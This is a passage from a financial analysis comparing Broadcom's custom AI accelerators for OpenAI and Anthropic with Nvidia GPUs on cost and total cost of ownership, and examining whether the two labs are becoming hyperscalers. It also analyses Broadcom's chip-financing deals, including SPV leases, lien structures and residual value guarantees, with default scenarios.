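At OpenAI's scale, the design cost hardly matters. The break-even number of 41,700 chips would draw 29 megawatts at 700 watts each, about a tenth of the 300-megawatt site that OpenAI was discussing in December. OpenAI's plan for 2027 is more than 40 times the break-even number. A company that needs 10,000 accelerators would lose money on the same design.

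The last case is the more serious risk for a large buyer. If a custom chip is delayed by a year, it may have to compete with a newer GPU generation than it was designed for, and each additional chip then adds to the loss. Labs that use custom chips therefore have to keep paying for new generations, as OpenAI is already doing with its second and third.

### Is a custom chip half the price?

Tan said in his prepared remarks that Jalapeño does its work at "half the cost of a GPU". Later in the call he told Stacy Rasgon that custom chips cost less than half as much. He did not make clear either time whether he meant the price per chip, gigawatt or token.

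The custom chip's cost advantage is much larger per chip than per gigawatt. Rasgon cited a competitor's figure of about $40 billion per gigawatt, or $40 a watt. At that rate, an 1,800-watt Rubin GPU and the equipment sold with it would bring in $72,000. At $25 a watt, the middle of Tan's range for Broadcom, a 700-watt Jalapeño would bring in $17,500. The custom chip costs about a quarter as much per chip but 63% as much per gigawatt. It would cost half as much per gigawatt only at the bottom of Tan's range, $20 billion.

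Some of the saving comes from a lower supplier margin. Nvidia had a gross margin of about 75% in the quarter to October 25. Broadcom's was 67% on all its chips and an estimated 60% on the AI chips it added in its third quarter. A chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000 at a 75% margin and $25,000 at 60%, which saves the buyer 38%. To sell for half the Nvidia price, or $20,000, at a 60% margin, the chip would have to cost $8,000 to make.

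Custom chips may well be cheaper to make. Jalapeño has less memory bandwidth than Rubin and one large computing die instead of two. But buyers lose part of that saving when they need more chips to do the same work.

OpenAI hasn't given its own figure. Ho said in a television interview that "it should drop it by a lot", apparently referring to the company's costs (Outlook Business, *OpenAI said its Jalapeno chip outperformed Nvidia’s GB300 in power efficiency*).

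The price gap may also change in 2027. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following fiscal year. If Nvidia charges more, custom chips will look cheaper by comparison, unless the same costs also raise Broadcom's prices.

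### Price and total cost of ownership

Total cost of ownership is everything a buyer pays over the life of the equipment, including the chips, the building and electricity. The building and electricity cost about the same whichever chips are used, so halving the chip price cuts the total by less than half.

As an example, take accelerators and networking that cost $40 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia and $20 billion from Broadcom, and last five years. The building and its cooling cost $15 billion and last fifteen years, and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaving out interest and staff, a gigawatt running around the clock costs:

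| $ billion a year | Custom chips | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and networking | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Building and cooling | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 5.6 | 9.6 |

The custom system is 42% cheaper to own. If the buyer had to spend another $5 billion on central processors and other equipment that Nvidia's price includes, the saving would shrink to 31%.

Cost per token then depends on how many tokens each system produces per gigawatt. In the basic example, Nvidia's system would match the custom system's cost per token if it produced about 1.7 times as many tokens. A cheaper chip can easily have a higher cost per token if it is slow, hard to program or often idle.

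A customer that is short of power has even more reason to care about output. Tan said AI labs might earn $30 billion a year per gigawatt. The custom chips in the example save $4 billion a year, or 13% of that revenue. A lab would therefore do just as well with the more expensive GPUs if they produced 13% more tokens and it could sell them all at the same price.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia relies on this argument. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned in November, said at the 2026 Computex trade show that with a gigawatt of power, "throughput per watt is revenue", according to SemiAnalysis. He added that it makes no sense to choose the wrong architecture just because the chips are cheaper. A 2026 Nvidia conference summary has the slogan "Cost per token defines leadership."

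Buck made the same case. He said the best way to lower the cost of a token is to make each generation of systems 10 to 30 times faster, and that cheaper GPUs or networks do much less. He also argued that Nvidia's power-management software lets an operator run up to 40% more racks on the same electricity supply. As evidence that Nvidia's GPUs have long service lives, he noted that Google's cloud still rents out Volta GPUs, a 2017 design.

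In July, Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin produces about 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell, at a tenth of the GB200's cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). SemiAnalysis analyzed results from Nvidia and CoreWeave and put the gain per megawatt at 5.4 times. It used GB200 results from 2025, when that system's software was at a similarly early stage, so the gain over a well-tuned GB200 today is probably smaller.

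Huang's standard, tokens per megawatt, doesn't necessarily favor Nvidia, since SemiAnalysis' comparison puts Jalapeño ahead of Vera Rubin on that measure. Nvidia's stronger argument is flexibility. In November 2025, it told analysts that its architecture runs every AI model and supports a broad range of software, according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Jalapeño's quick success with outside models weakens that argument for inference, but not for training or for the many companies that will never design a chip.

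Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt also rises as its systems improve. Huang said in November 2025 that it was $20 billion to $25 billion with Hopper and about $30 billion with Grace Blackwell, and would be higher with Rubin. That fits the $40 billion Rasgon cited. Customers evidently accept the higher price when they expect to earn it back from the extra output.

### How their sales compare

Nvidia's and Broadcom's quarters end about a week apart, so they are easy to compare. The gap in dollars is larger than the gap in computing power delivered, because Nvidia's figures include complete systems.

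| | Nvidia data center revenue | Broadcom AI revenue | Broadcom as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 26 / August 2 | $89.0 billion, up 117% | $16.7 billion, up 221% | 19% |
| Quarter to October 25 / November 1 | $107.6 billion, up 110% | $21.7 billion (guidance), up 236% | 20% |

Broadcom is growing faster in percentage terms, but Nvidia is adding far more revenue in dollars. Nvidia's data center revenue rose by $18.6 billion between the July quarter, reported in August (Nvidia, 2026), and the October quarter, which is more than all of Broadcom's third-quarter AI revenue. Vera Rubin alone brought in $20 billion, nearly as much as Broadcom expected from all its AI chips over about the same three months.

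Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January, more than analysts expected (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). It also raised its growth outlook for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%, Kerravala reported. These forecasts and Nvidia's results so far imply roughly $740 billion in revenue for the twelve months from late January 2027. Broadcom could meet its forecast of $115 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027 even if Nvidia grows quickly.

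Custom chips may nevertheless be affecting Nvidia's sales to the largest buyers. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, and AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. Revenue from the second group rose 195% over the year, which, given the growth of the whole segment, implies that revenue from hyperscalers rose about 71%. Hyperscalers are also the companies most able to design their own chips. But the figures can't show whether custom chips caused the difference, because hyperscalers and AI labs also rent Nvidia GPUs from AI clouds such as CoreWeave, whose purchases count toward the faster-growing group.

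## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers

Anthropic and OpenAI run most of their models in data centers owned by other companies, some of which would rather install their own chips or Nvidia's. On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how freely the labs can choose their chips. He said they depend on cloud providers, and sometimes on companies with ties to Nvidia, for land, power and buildings. He asked why Tan was so certain that the labs' business would go to Broadcom in 2027 or 2028.

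Tan agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud companies today. He said that in the long term they will be "no different from a hyperscaler" and will run their own data centers, a remark CRN also reported. He insisted that this change was already happening, but he didn't say who chooses the chips in the data centers they rent until it is complete.

The company that buys the chips for a data center usually chooses them. Broadcom sells no accelerators when Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips, but Anthropic can order TPUs from Broadcom if it leases an empty building. Tan's forecast for 2028 therefore depends partly on how quickly the labs start choosing their own chips.

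### What makes a company a hyperscaler

"Hyperscaler" has no official definition. People use it for companies with enormous data centers, but Google and Amazon, the clearest examples, have several other things in common:

| Test | Google and Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns or controls its sites | Yes | Developing one large site; leases or rents the rest | Leases some dedicated sites; rents the rest |
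| Designs its own hardware | Yes, including TPUs and Trainium | Yes, with Broadcom | Relies on other companies' chips |
| Operates at very large scale | Yes | Yes, if its 2028 plans hold | Yes |
| Sells computing to others | Yes, through its cloud | Sells access to its models | Sells access to its models |
| Pays for new capacity from its own cash flow | Mostly | No | No |

Some of these tests are more useful than others. Google and Amazon lease some of their buildings from developers and borrow some of the money they spend, so a hyperscaler doesn't need to own all its buildings or pay for everything in cash. It doesn't have to rent out machines either. Most people in the industry call Meta a hyperscaler, though it built its data centers mainly for its own apps.

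Tan uses "hyperscaler" even more loosely. He described the labs as future "first party" providers, meaning they would offer their models to the world from computing capacity they control. By that standard, selling access to Claude or ChatGPT counts as selling a computing service. But Anthropic's customers get only Anthropic's models, whereas Amazon's cloud customers can run almost any software on the machines they rent.

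OpenAI is closer to a hyperscaler in hardware design, while Anthropic has gone further in leasing dedicated sites. Both labs need other companies' money to fund their planned capacity.

### Where Anthropic gets its computing

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers. Anthropic also signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, Forlini reported. SpaceX owns the Nvidia GPUs that provide it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Anthropic's deal with Amazon near $100 billion. Forkast also lists 2 gigawatts of AMD accelerators for Anthropic, starting in the first half of 2027.

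| Supplier | Size of the arrangement | Chips | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | TPUs | Google |
| Amazon | Reportedly near $100 billion | Trainium | Amazon |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX |
| AMD | 2 GW | AMD GPUs | Probably Anthropic |
| Broadcom | 1 GW in 2026 and, on Tan's plan, 5 GW in 2027 | TPUs | Anthropic |

Anthropic calls its alternative to cloud providers Anthropic Direct. The company leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex*, reported that the first of these facilities opened this year and that the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

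Anthropic is arranging to lease more data centers. In August, it announced a partnership with the investors Macquarie and GIC to create Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie (2026) said its funds and GIC would own the platform, with Anthropic as the anchor tenant. Cape Fear Advisors also found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in the developer TeraWulf's filings, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. In September, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported early talks about leasing up to another gigawatt from a developer controlled by the investment firm Apollo.

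By June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, but it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Its total obligations have grown since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites a November 10 amendment to the filing for $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations. These are mostly for computing and include the cloud contracts and Anthropic Direct.

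### OpenAI's site in Georgia

One OpenAI project, a data center campus in Effingham County, Georgia, looks much more like a hyperscaler's. OpenAI is designing and developing the campus and is contracting with the local utility for 3.2 gigawatts of power. According to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, the power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032.

Sachin Katti, who leads OpenAI's computing strategy, expects the full campus to cost more than $30 billion. That is roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, which probably covers the buildings and power but not the chips. 金融界's *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for partners to finance and build the campus and might operate part of it itself. Katti wants OpenAI to lead the design because it has learned from two or three generations of AI data centers how to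 build them faster and more cheaply. OpenAI also plans to publish its designs as a standard for others, as Meta did with its Open Compute Project in 2011.

The campus will supply little of the capacity behind Broadcom's forecast, though. Tan expects OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts in 2028, but only the first few hundred megawatts of the campus should be running that year. Even 500 megawatts would be only about a tenth of what he expects, and some of that could start running after Broadcom's fiscal year ends in October. OpenAI will need other companies' buildings for nearly all the rest, such as the 300-megawatt SB Energy site it was discussing in December.

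OpenAI also has large cloud contracts to use up. In late 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud and $38 billion from Amazon's. Broadcom can still sell chips for use under some cloud contracts, since Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, but OpenAI needs Microsoft to agree to buy them.

### A rented building full of leased chips

Anthropic's first gigawatt from Broadcom is hard to classify. According to Epoch AI, investors in such deals lend to a separate company that owns the chips, and a similar company can own the data center. The lab's payments to lease the chips or rent the building repay the lenders. Under this arrangement, Anthropic would own neither the building nor the chips, and an outside operator might run the site.

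Anthropic is not a hyperscaler if the term requires owning the infrastructure. It is a very large tenant, but it chose the chips and decides which models run on them. That control matters more to Broadcom than ownership does, because the order comes from Anthropic and not from a cloud company with its own chip.

The length of the contracts supports this view. Anthropic's leases on Broadcom's equipment run for five years, while some of its power and facility agreements run for 20. If Anthropic stays for the full term and replaces the chips every five years, it will equip the same building four times and can choose a different supplier each time.

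But a tenant has limited control. It can't install chips if the developer doesn't finish the building, and if it stops paying, the lenders will have a say in what happens to the equipment. Google can reassign a building it owns or sell old servers without asking a landlord or a lender. "Hyperscaler" reasonably describes how much computing Anthropic will use, but it overstates the company's independence.

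### Do the labs want their own capacity?

Anthropic gives good reasons for depending less on cloud providers. In its filing, it warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it in AI and could put their own computing needs first. They could also learn about Anthropic's business from what it rents. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to take a growing share of its investment in computing.

Leasing chips and a building separately could cost much less than renting GPUs from a cloud. 22V Research (2026) estimates that recent deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin with the AI clouds Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 billion per gigawatt a year, while a building with power but no chips costs $2 billion. The first Broadcom financing raised $35 billion for a gigawatt, or $7 billion a year over a five-year lease. With the building, the total would be about $9 billion a year, compared with $16 billion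 for the rented GPUs. The real gap is smaller, because this leaves out interest and the cost of running the site, and the chips don't do the same amount of work.

The labs' deals suggest that their priority is instead to get computing capacity as soon as possible, from any supplier. Anthropic made its SpaceX deals in the same months that it was setting up Anthropic Direct, and it says in its filing that customers want more computing than it can get.

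Anthropic says it intends to replace the short-term part of that rented capacity as its dedicated sites open. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company received $5.0 billion of computing in the third quarter under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. The Google contract is much harder to leave because of its minimum payment. For now, the labs seem to want first-party capacity in addition to cloud capacity.

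### Can they build and run it?

Neither lab has run data centers on this scale. Google and Amazon have spent about two decades learning how to choose sites, negotiate with utilities and keep huge numbers of servers working. Anthropic mostly relies on partners for that experience. They find the land and power, put up the buildings and manage them afterward, so Tan's statement that the labs will "run their own data centers" does not yet describe Anthropic well.

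Anthropic has started to buy some of the data center equipment that takes longest to obtain itself. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reported what was then the largest purchase of power-generation equipment by an AI company. The price is about seven times what Anthropic spent on all property and equipment in the first half of the year. On-site generators can reduce the time a developer waits for a grid connection, but Anthropic takes on uncapped fuel costs at some planned facilities.

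The partners' finances may be a bigger problem than Anthropic's inexperience. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion, or 24%, of the about $895.4 billion in commitments listed at the start of November either could be terminated or depended on conditions such as the supplier's financing, facilities or permits. Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda agreement ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility.

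Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that conditional amount by the end of September 2027, so the rest is a much greater risk to Broadcom's forecast for fiscal 2028 than to the one for 2027. A failed Lambda or Nscale project wouldn't necessarily hurt Broadcom, because 22V Research links those deals to Nvidia's chips. Anthropic might even look for TPUs to replace the lost chips. But the developers of Anthropic's dedicated sites also have to borrow, and lenders who pull back from one AI data center may well pull back from others.

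OpenAI's record is mixed too. It has cut back projects in Britain and Norway and decided not to expand its main Stargate campus in Texas. It may be spending carefully ahead of a possible stock market listing, but these decisions show that a company can scale back an announced site before it opens.

### Will they choose Broadcom's chips?

A lab that controls its sites can choose Broadcom or another supplier. Anthropic already runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, and it has spent years on software that sends each job to a suitable chip. This makes it easier for Anthropic to adopt more TPUs or to stop adopting them.

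Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and put off larger purchases of accelerators "until our specific compute needs are more certain". It usually buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If Broadcom grows evenly, the busiest part of its fiscal 2028 will be May to October 2028. On its usual schedule, Anthropic would decide on capacity due in those months between November 2026 and October 2027, after Tan gave his forecast in September 2026.

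Global Data Center Hub noted that the filing mentions an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031 but leaves it out of the table of commitments. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the amount raised for the first, that would pay for about 4 gigawatts over four years, while Tan has "clear line of sight" to 10 gigawatts in 2028 alone. The comparison is rough because the filing may count some TPUs elsewhere.

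Money could also influence the decision. Arya asked whether the labs' funding partners dictate their choice of chips, and Broadcom is now one of those partners. Forlini reported that Broadcom offers Anthropic up to $42 billion in potential financing, compared with $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to order from Broadcom while the offer lasts, but a rival with better terms could win later orders. AMD is already committing up to $5 billion of equity investment alongside its chips, according to Forkast.

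22V Research expects Broadcom's XPUs to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade, with Nvidia's share peaking in 2027. That supports the direction of Tan's forecast but not necessarily its speed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity from all suppliers at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. That capacity would grow by a little over 10 gigawatts in two years, while Tan plans to add 15 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips alone.

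Some of those chips could replace capacity that Anthropic gives up, such as SpaceX's, and "over 15" is a minimum. At Tan's price per gigawatt, Broadcom's revenue forecasts also imply only about 12 to 17 gigawatts for all customers. If Anthropic took half, its 6 to 8.5 gigawatts would fit within its expected growth but leave only about 1.5 to 4 gigawatts for all other sources of computing. AMD's 2 gigawatts alone would take up at least half of that remainder.

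## Who pays for the chips and who bears the risk

Anthropic and OpenAI want more chips than they can pay for from their current income, so Broadcom has recruited banks and investment firms to buy chips and rent them to the labs. It has announced two such deals, both for Anthropic, worth $98 billion in total. Broadcom gets paid when it delivers the chips, but it has promised to cover much of any loss the lenders suffer.

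### How the structure works

In the June deal, Broadcom had originally agreed to buy AI racks built around its own chips and lease them to a customer, evidently Anthropic. On June 8, it transferred those agreements to an outside investor, according to its 10-Q.

Investors in such deals usually set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to the lab for five years. The lab's rent covers the interest and gradually repays the loans.

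The loans include first-lien and second-lien debt. A lien is a lender's legal claim on an asset, in this case the chips. First-lien lenders get all their money back before second-lien lenders get any, so they take less risk and normally accept a lower interest rate.

Lenders usually bear the risk that equipment's residual value, which is its worth when a lease ends, will be low, according to *Wall Street’s New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk* (Duprey, 2026). Here, Broadcom, the company selling the chips, has provided a residual value guarantee, agreeing to pay the difference if the equipment is worth less than an agreed amount.

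| Party | Contributes | Gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five years of rent | Use of the chips | The chips become outdated while it still owes rent |
| First-lien lenders | Most of the loan | Interest and the first claim on the chips | The chips sell for too little and Broadcom can't make up the difference |
| Second-lien lenders | The rest of the loan | Higher interest and the second claim | The first-lien lenders take most of the sale price |
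| Broadcom | Chips and a guarantee | The sale price on delivery | The chips are worth less than the amount it guaranteed |

### The AI XPV platform

Broadcom launched its financing platform, AI XPV, on June 9 with Apollo and Blackstone as the first investors. Broadcom (2026) says the platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo led the first $35 billion, which pays for the gigawatt of Ironwood chips that Anthropic is deploying this year. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. The two deals announced so far cover only about 14% of the plan.

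Before the first deal closed, *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, listed the deal's reported layers of debt as about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. The chips were reportedly going to data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

The June announcement didn't explain Broadcom's own part in the deal. Campbell and Pau reported in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that the company was providing a key financial backstop, which they called a "risky move".

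Broadcom guarantees the customer's lease payments for five years, according to its 10-Q. Its maximum exposure is $29 billion, or 83% of the $35 billion. The exposure rises as the racks go into service and falls as the customer pays. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, which would reduce what it owes.

Broadcom's backstop in the June agreement applies if Anthropic stops paying, which could happen early in the lease, when the SPV still owes nearly all of the debt. Broadcom is therefore exposed both to Anthropic's finances and to the resale price of the chips. "Residual value guarantee" is too narrow a name for this agreement, because a guarantee of the chips' value at the end of the lease would matter only after five years of rent had repaid most of the debt.

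On the September call, Jack Adair of Melius asked whether $29 billion was about right for Broadcom's guarantee on each further gigawatt. Thuener, the chief financial officer, said that each deal would have its own features and that she couldn't give an overall maximum. At that rate, guarantees for 20 gigawatts would total $580 billion. The peak amount guaranteed at any one time would be lower, since Anthropic would be paying off the early leases while later ones were starting.

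### The $63 billion deal for Anthropic

The second deal came on October 26. A new SPV will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the first-lien loans, and Blackstone alone is providing the committed second-lien money. Broadcom's residual value support equals the full amount of the first-lien loans.

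The companies didn't disclose the size of the first lien, according to *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*, 杨's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. The outlet had described an earlier version of the deal with $42 billion of senior debt, which relied on Broadcom's credit, and $18 billion of junior debt. If the senior share is still 70%, the first lien is about $44 billion.

The joint announcement also didn't say what would make Broadcom pay. The next day, Broadcom filed a notice with the regulator under the heading for direct financial obligations and off-balance-sheet arrangements, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). The June terms are the best available guide to what the October guarantee covers, though Thuener warned that later deals could differ.

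Anthropic's leases help show how much capacity these deals pay for. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story, put one five-year lease of TPU capacity at $125.2 billion. Duprey gave $161.2 billion, excluding interest, for all of Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom. The difference is $36 billion, very close to the cost of the first gigawatt. The $125.2 billion lease also works out to about $36 billion per gigawatt when divided by the 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom announced in April.

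The leases therefore probably cover about 4.5 gigawatts, with 1 gigawatt for 2026 and 3.5 of the 5 gigawatts that Tan expects in 2027. At the same price, the $63 billion pays for about 1.8 gigawatts. Investors would still have to finance more than 3 of the 5 gigawatts planned for 2027.

The financing looks much more complete when measured in dollars than in gigawatts. If Anthropic accounts for half of Broadcom's XPU revenue in fiscal 2027, it will buy about $42 billion of chips that year, which $63 billion would more than cover. The two measures differ because the gigawatt plans don't match the revenue forecasts. The $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028 depends more on deals that Broadcom hasn't announced.

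### Chips for OpenAI

Wallstreetcn also reported in early October that Broadcom planned to raise $30 billion of debt for OpenAI. The amount is plausible because, at Tan's price of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño planned for 2027 would cost $26 billion to $39 billion.

It also fits an August report, SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*, which cited Bloomberg's sources as saying that Broadcom wanted to borrow for Anthropic and "other companies". The senior notes would total $60 billion to $70 billion, and the junior notes about $30 billion. OpenAI's $30 billion and Anthropic's $63 billion add up to $93 billion, most of the amount in that report.

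Lenders have more reason to want a guarantee on OpenAI's Jalapeño chips than on TPUs, because Google could use TPUs that Anthropic no longer wanted. Microsoft might use some of OpenAI's chips, but mostly to run OpenAI's models. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, demand for those models would probably be weak too.

### If the lease stops

Suppose Anthropic stops paying on the $63 billion deal just after all the chips are in place, before it has repaid any of the debt. The first-lien lenders are owed $44 billion and the second-lien lenders $19 billion. The SPV sells the chips for $30 billion, all of which goes to the first-lien lenders. Broadcom pays them the remaining $14 billion, and the second-lien lenders get nothing.

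The table shows the losses for this and three other sale prices, ignoring interest and legal costs:

| Chips sell for | First-lien lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Second-lien lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0 | 0 | $13 billion |
| $30 billion | 0 | $14 billion | $19 billion |
| $15 billion | 0 | $29 billion | $19 billion |
| Nothing | 0 | $44 billion | $19 billion |

Broadcom had $24 billion of cash at the end of the third quarter. A $14 billion payment would use 58% of that cash and would about equal the company's free cash flow for the quarter. Broadcom could afford this loss, but to pay the full $44 billion it would have to borrow or wait for more cash to come in.

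The risk falls as Anthropic pays rent. Suppose two years of rent repay $25 billion of the first-lien debt, leaving $19 billion outstanding. If the chips then sell for $30 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the second-lien lenders lose about $8 billion. If they sell for $15 billion, Broadcom pays about $4 billion to cover the shortfall on the first lien.

Anthropic is the tenant in both deals, so an early default would probably affect both. If the chips in the June deal also sold for 48% of their cost, they would bring in about $17 billion, leaving up to $12 billion for Broadcom to pay under its $29 billion backstop. Broadcom would then pay about $26 billion across both deals, slightly more than it holds in cash.

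Broadcom would have to pay just as it lost its largest expected source of new orders, while it still owed its suppliers for parts. The TPUs' resale price would also fall, because a huge number of them would come onto the market when their largest user had disappeared.

Newer chips also lower the value of old ones. If the TPU v8i does the same work as Ironwood for 44% less, as Google's best-case figure implies, a buyer who could get either chip should pay no more than 56% of the original price for an unused Ironwood system. The $35 billion of equipment in the June deal would then be worth about $19 billion, which is $10 billion less than Broadcom's maximum exposure.

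A shortage could keep prices much higher than this. A buyer who can't get a v8i for a year might pay more for a working Ironwood, especially if the rack is already installed in a building with power. But Broadcom's guarantee matters most when AI labs are struggling, and a shortage is less likely then.

### Paying rent with notes

Thuener said Broadcom uses outside partners for the AI XPV platform "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". But Broadcom also has an agreement with Anthropic that is much closer to a direct loan.

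An agreement in effect since March 31 lets Anthropic pay rent with up to $42 billion of notes. Anthropic can't draw the money as cash, according to the contracts that Rijo examined. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

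The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. They can convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom might own part of its largest customer. Broadcom can also bring in a financing partner, which would reduce the amount it lends itself. Anthropic told investors that it didn't expect to issue any notes before its stock market listing.

It isn't clear how the notes would work for chips that an SPV owns. The SPV's lenders need cash, so if Anthropic paid its rent in notes, Broadcom or another partner would presumably have to supply that cash.

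Broadcom has some protection as a creditor. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and Anthropic may have to add more. Certain defaults could make much of the remaining lease debt due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. These terms could turn a temporary cash shortage at Anthropic into a much larger problem.

Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest". For example, Broadcom could finance its own chips on easier terms than a rival could offer, or raise prices once Anthropic depends on it.

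### Is the financing circular?

In circular financing, a seller gives or lends money to a customer, or helps it borrow, and the customer uses the money to buy the seller's products. The seller reports higher sales, but those sales may depend on the seller's willingness to take risk rather than on the customer's ability to pay.

The AI XPV deals are partly circular. The cash comes from outside lenders, who will lose money if the chips are worth little. But if the chips in the October deal proved worthless, Broadcom would have to pay $44 billion of the $63 billion. Outsiders bear the risk without Broadcom's protection on only the last 30%, and on only about 17% in the June deal. The notes are more clearly circular, because Broadcom would be lending Anthropic the money to rent Broadcom's own equipment.

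In its defense, Broadcom says the customers already want the chips. Thuener said the platform helps "where demand is already locked in", and Tan called the plans for 2028 "real demand". He compared Anthropic and OpenAI to "two geniuses" in outer Mongolia who need to go to college, and Broadcom to someone helping to arrange the money.

The demand seems real, since Anthropic has been renting computing capacity from almost every supplier it can find. But critics mainly doubt that the labs will be able to pay.

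Tan said the October deal "validates that there is capital available" to finance AI's growth. The deal partly supports his view, since lenders agreed to provide a very large sum, but Broadcom protects most of it. Wallstreetcn reported that the junior part of the earlier $60 billion version would have to wait for Anthropic's stock market listing. The lenders with the least protection apparently wanted Anthropic to raise more money first.

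A better argument for Broadcom is that the guarantees put its profit at risk more than its existing wealth. If the whole $63 billion goes to Broadcom for chips with a 60% gross margin, it earns $38 billion of gross profit. Paying $14 billion after a default would still leave $24 billion. If only half reaches Broadcom, its gross profit would be about $19 billion. Broadcom would lose money overall only if the chips sold after a default for less than about $6 billion in the first case, or about $25 billion (40% of the $63 billion) in the second. Either way, it would need enough cash on hand when the payment came due.

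### Are the guarantees "modest"?

In September, Thuener described Broadcom's residual value guarantees as "modest" and low risk, saying they were supported by the labs' profitability and the chips' lasting value. Broadcom's maximum exposure was then $29 billion. An estimated $44 billion added in October brings it to about $73 billion, or 74% of the money raised.

That is also more than Broadcom's $59.6 billion of fixed-rate debt, and about nine months of operating income at the third-quarter GAAP rate would not cover it. Credit-rating agencies can count some or all of a guarantee as debt. How much they count depends largely on how likely they think a payment is, so whether the guarantee is "low risk" matters more to Broadcom's credit than whether it is "modest".

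The first deal's risk may well be low in any single year. Anthropic's leases are non-cancelable except in a default, and Broadcom could use the equipment elsewhere. But both protections Thuener named depend on the AI boom. If AI companies' revenue fell sharply, the labs would have trouble paying and their chips would lose value at the same time.

Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co. told Reuters that the market has made "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all this financing. Duprey noted that losses could also reach annuity holders, because Blackstone manages $290 billion for insurers within its $550 billion credit business. But even if Blackstone kept the entire $19 billion second lien and lost all of it, the loss would equal about 3.5% of the credit business. Savers would be in danger mainly if many similar deals failed together.

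### Nvidia's program

Broadcom is partly responding to Nvidia. In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion for AI construction and help customers finance its chips, according to 杨. Analyst Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research told Reuters that Nvidia was putting "a massive amount of its balance sheet" to work and that Broadcom had to follow.

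The two programs are nominally similar in size. Nvidia's is larger than the $98 billion Broadcom has announced but smaller than the $700 billion that 20 gigawatts might cost. Both totals are amounts the companies hope to raise over time.

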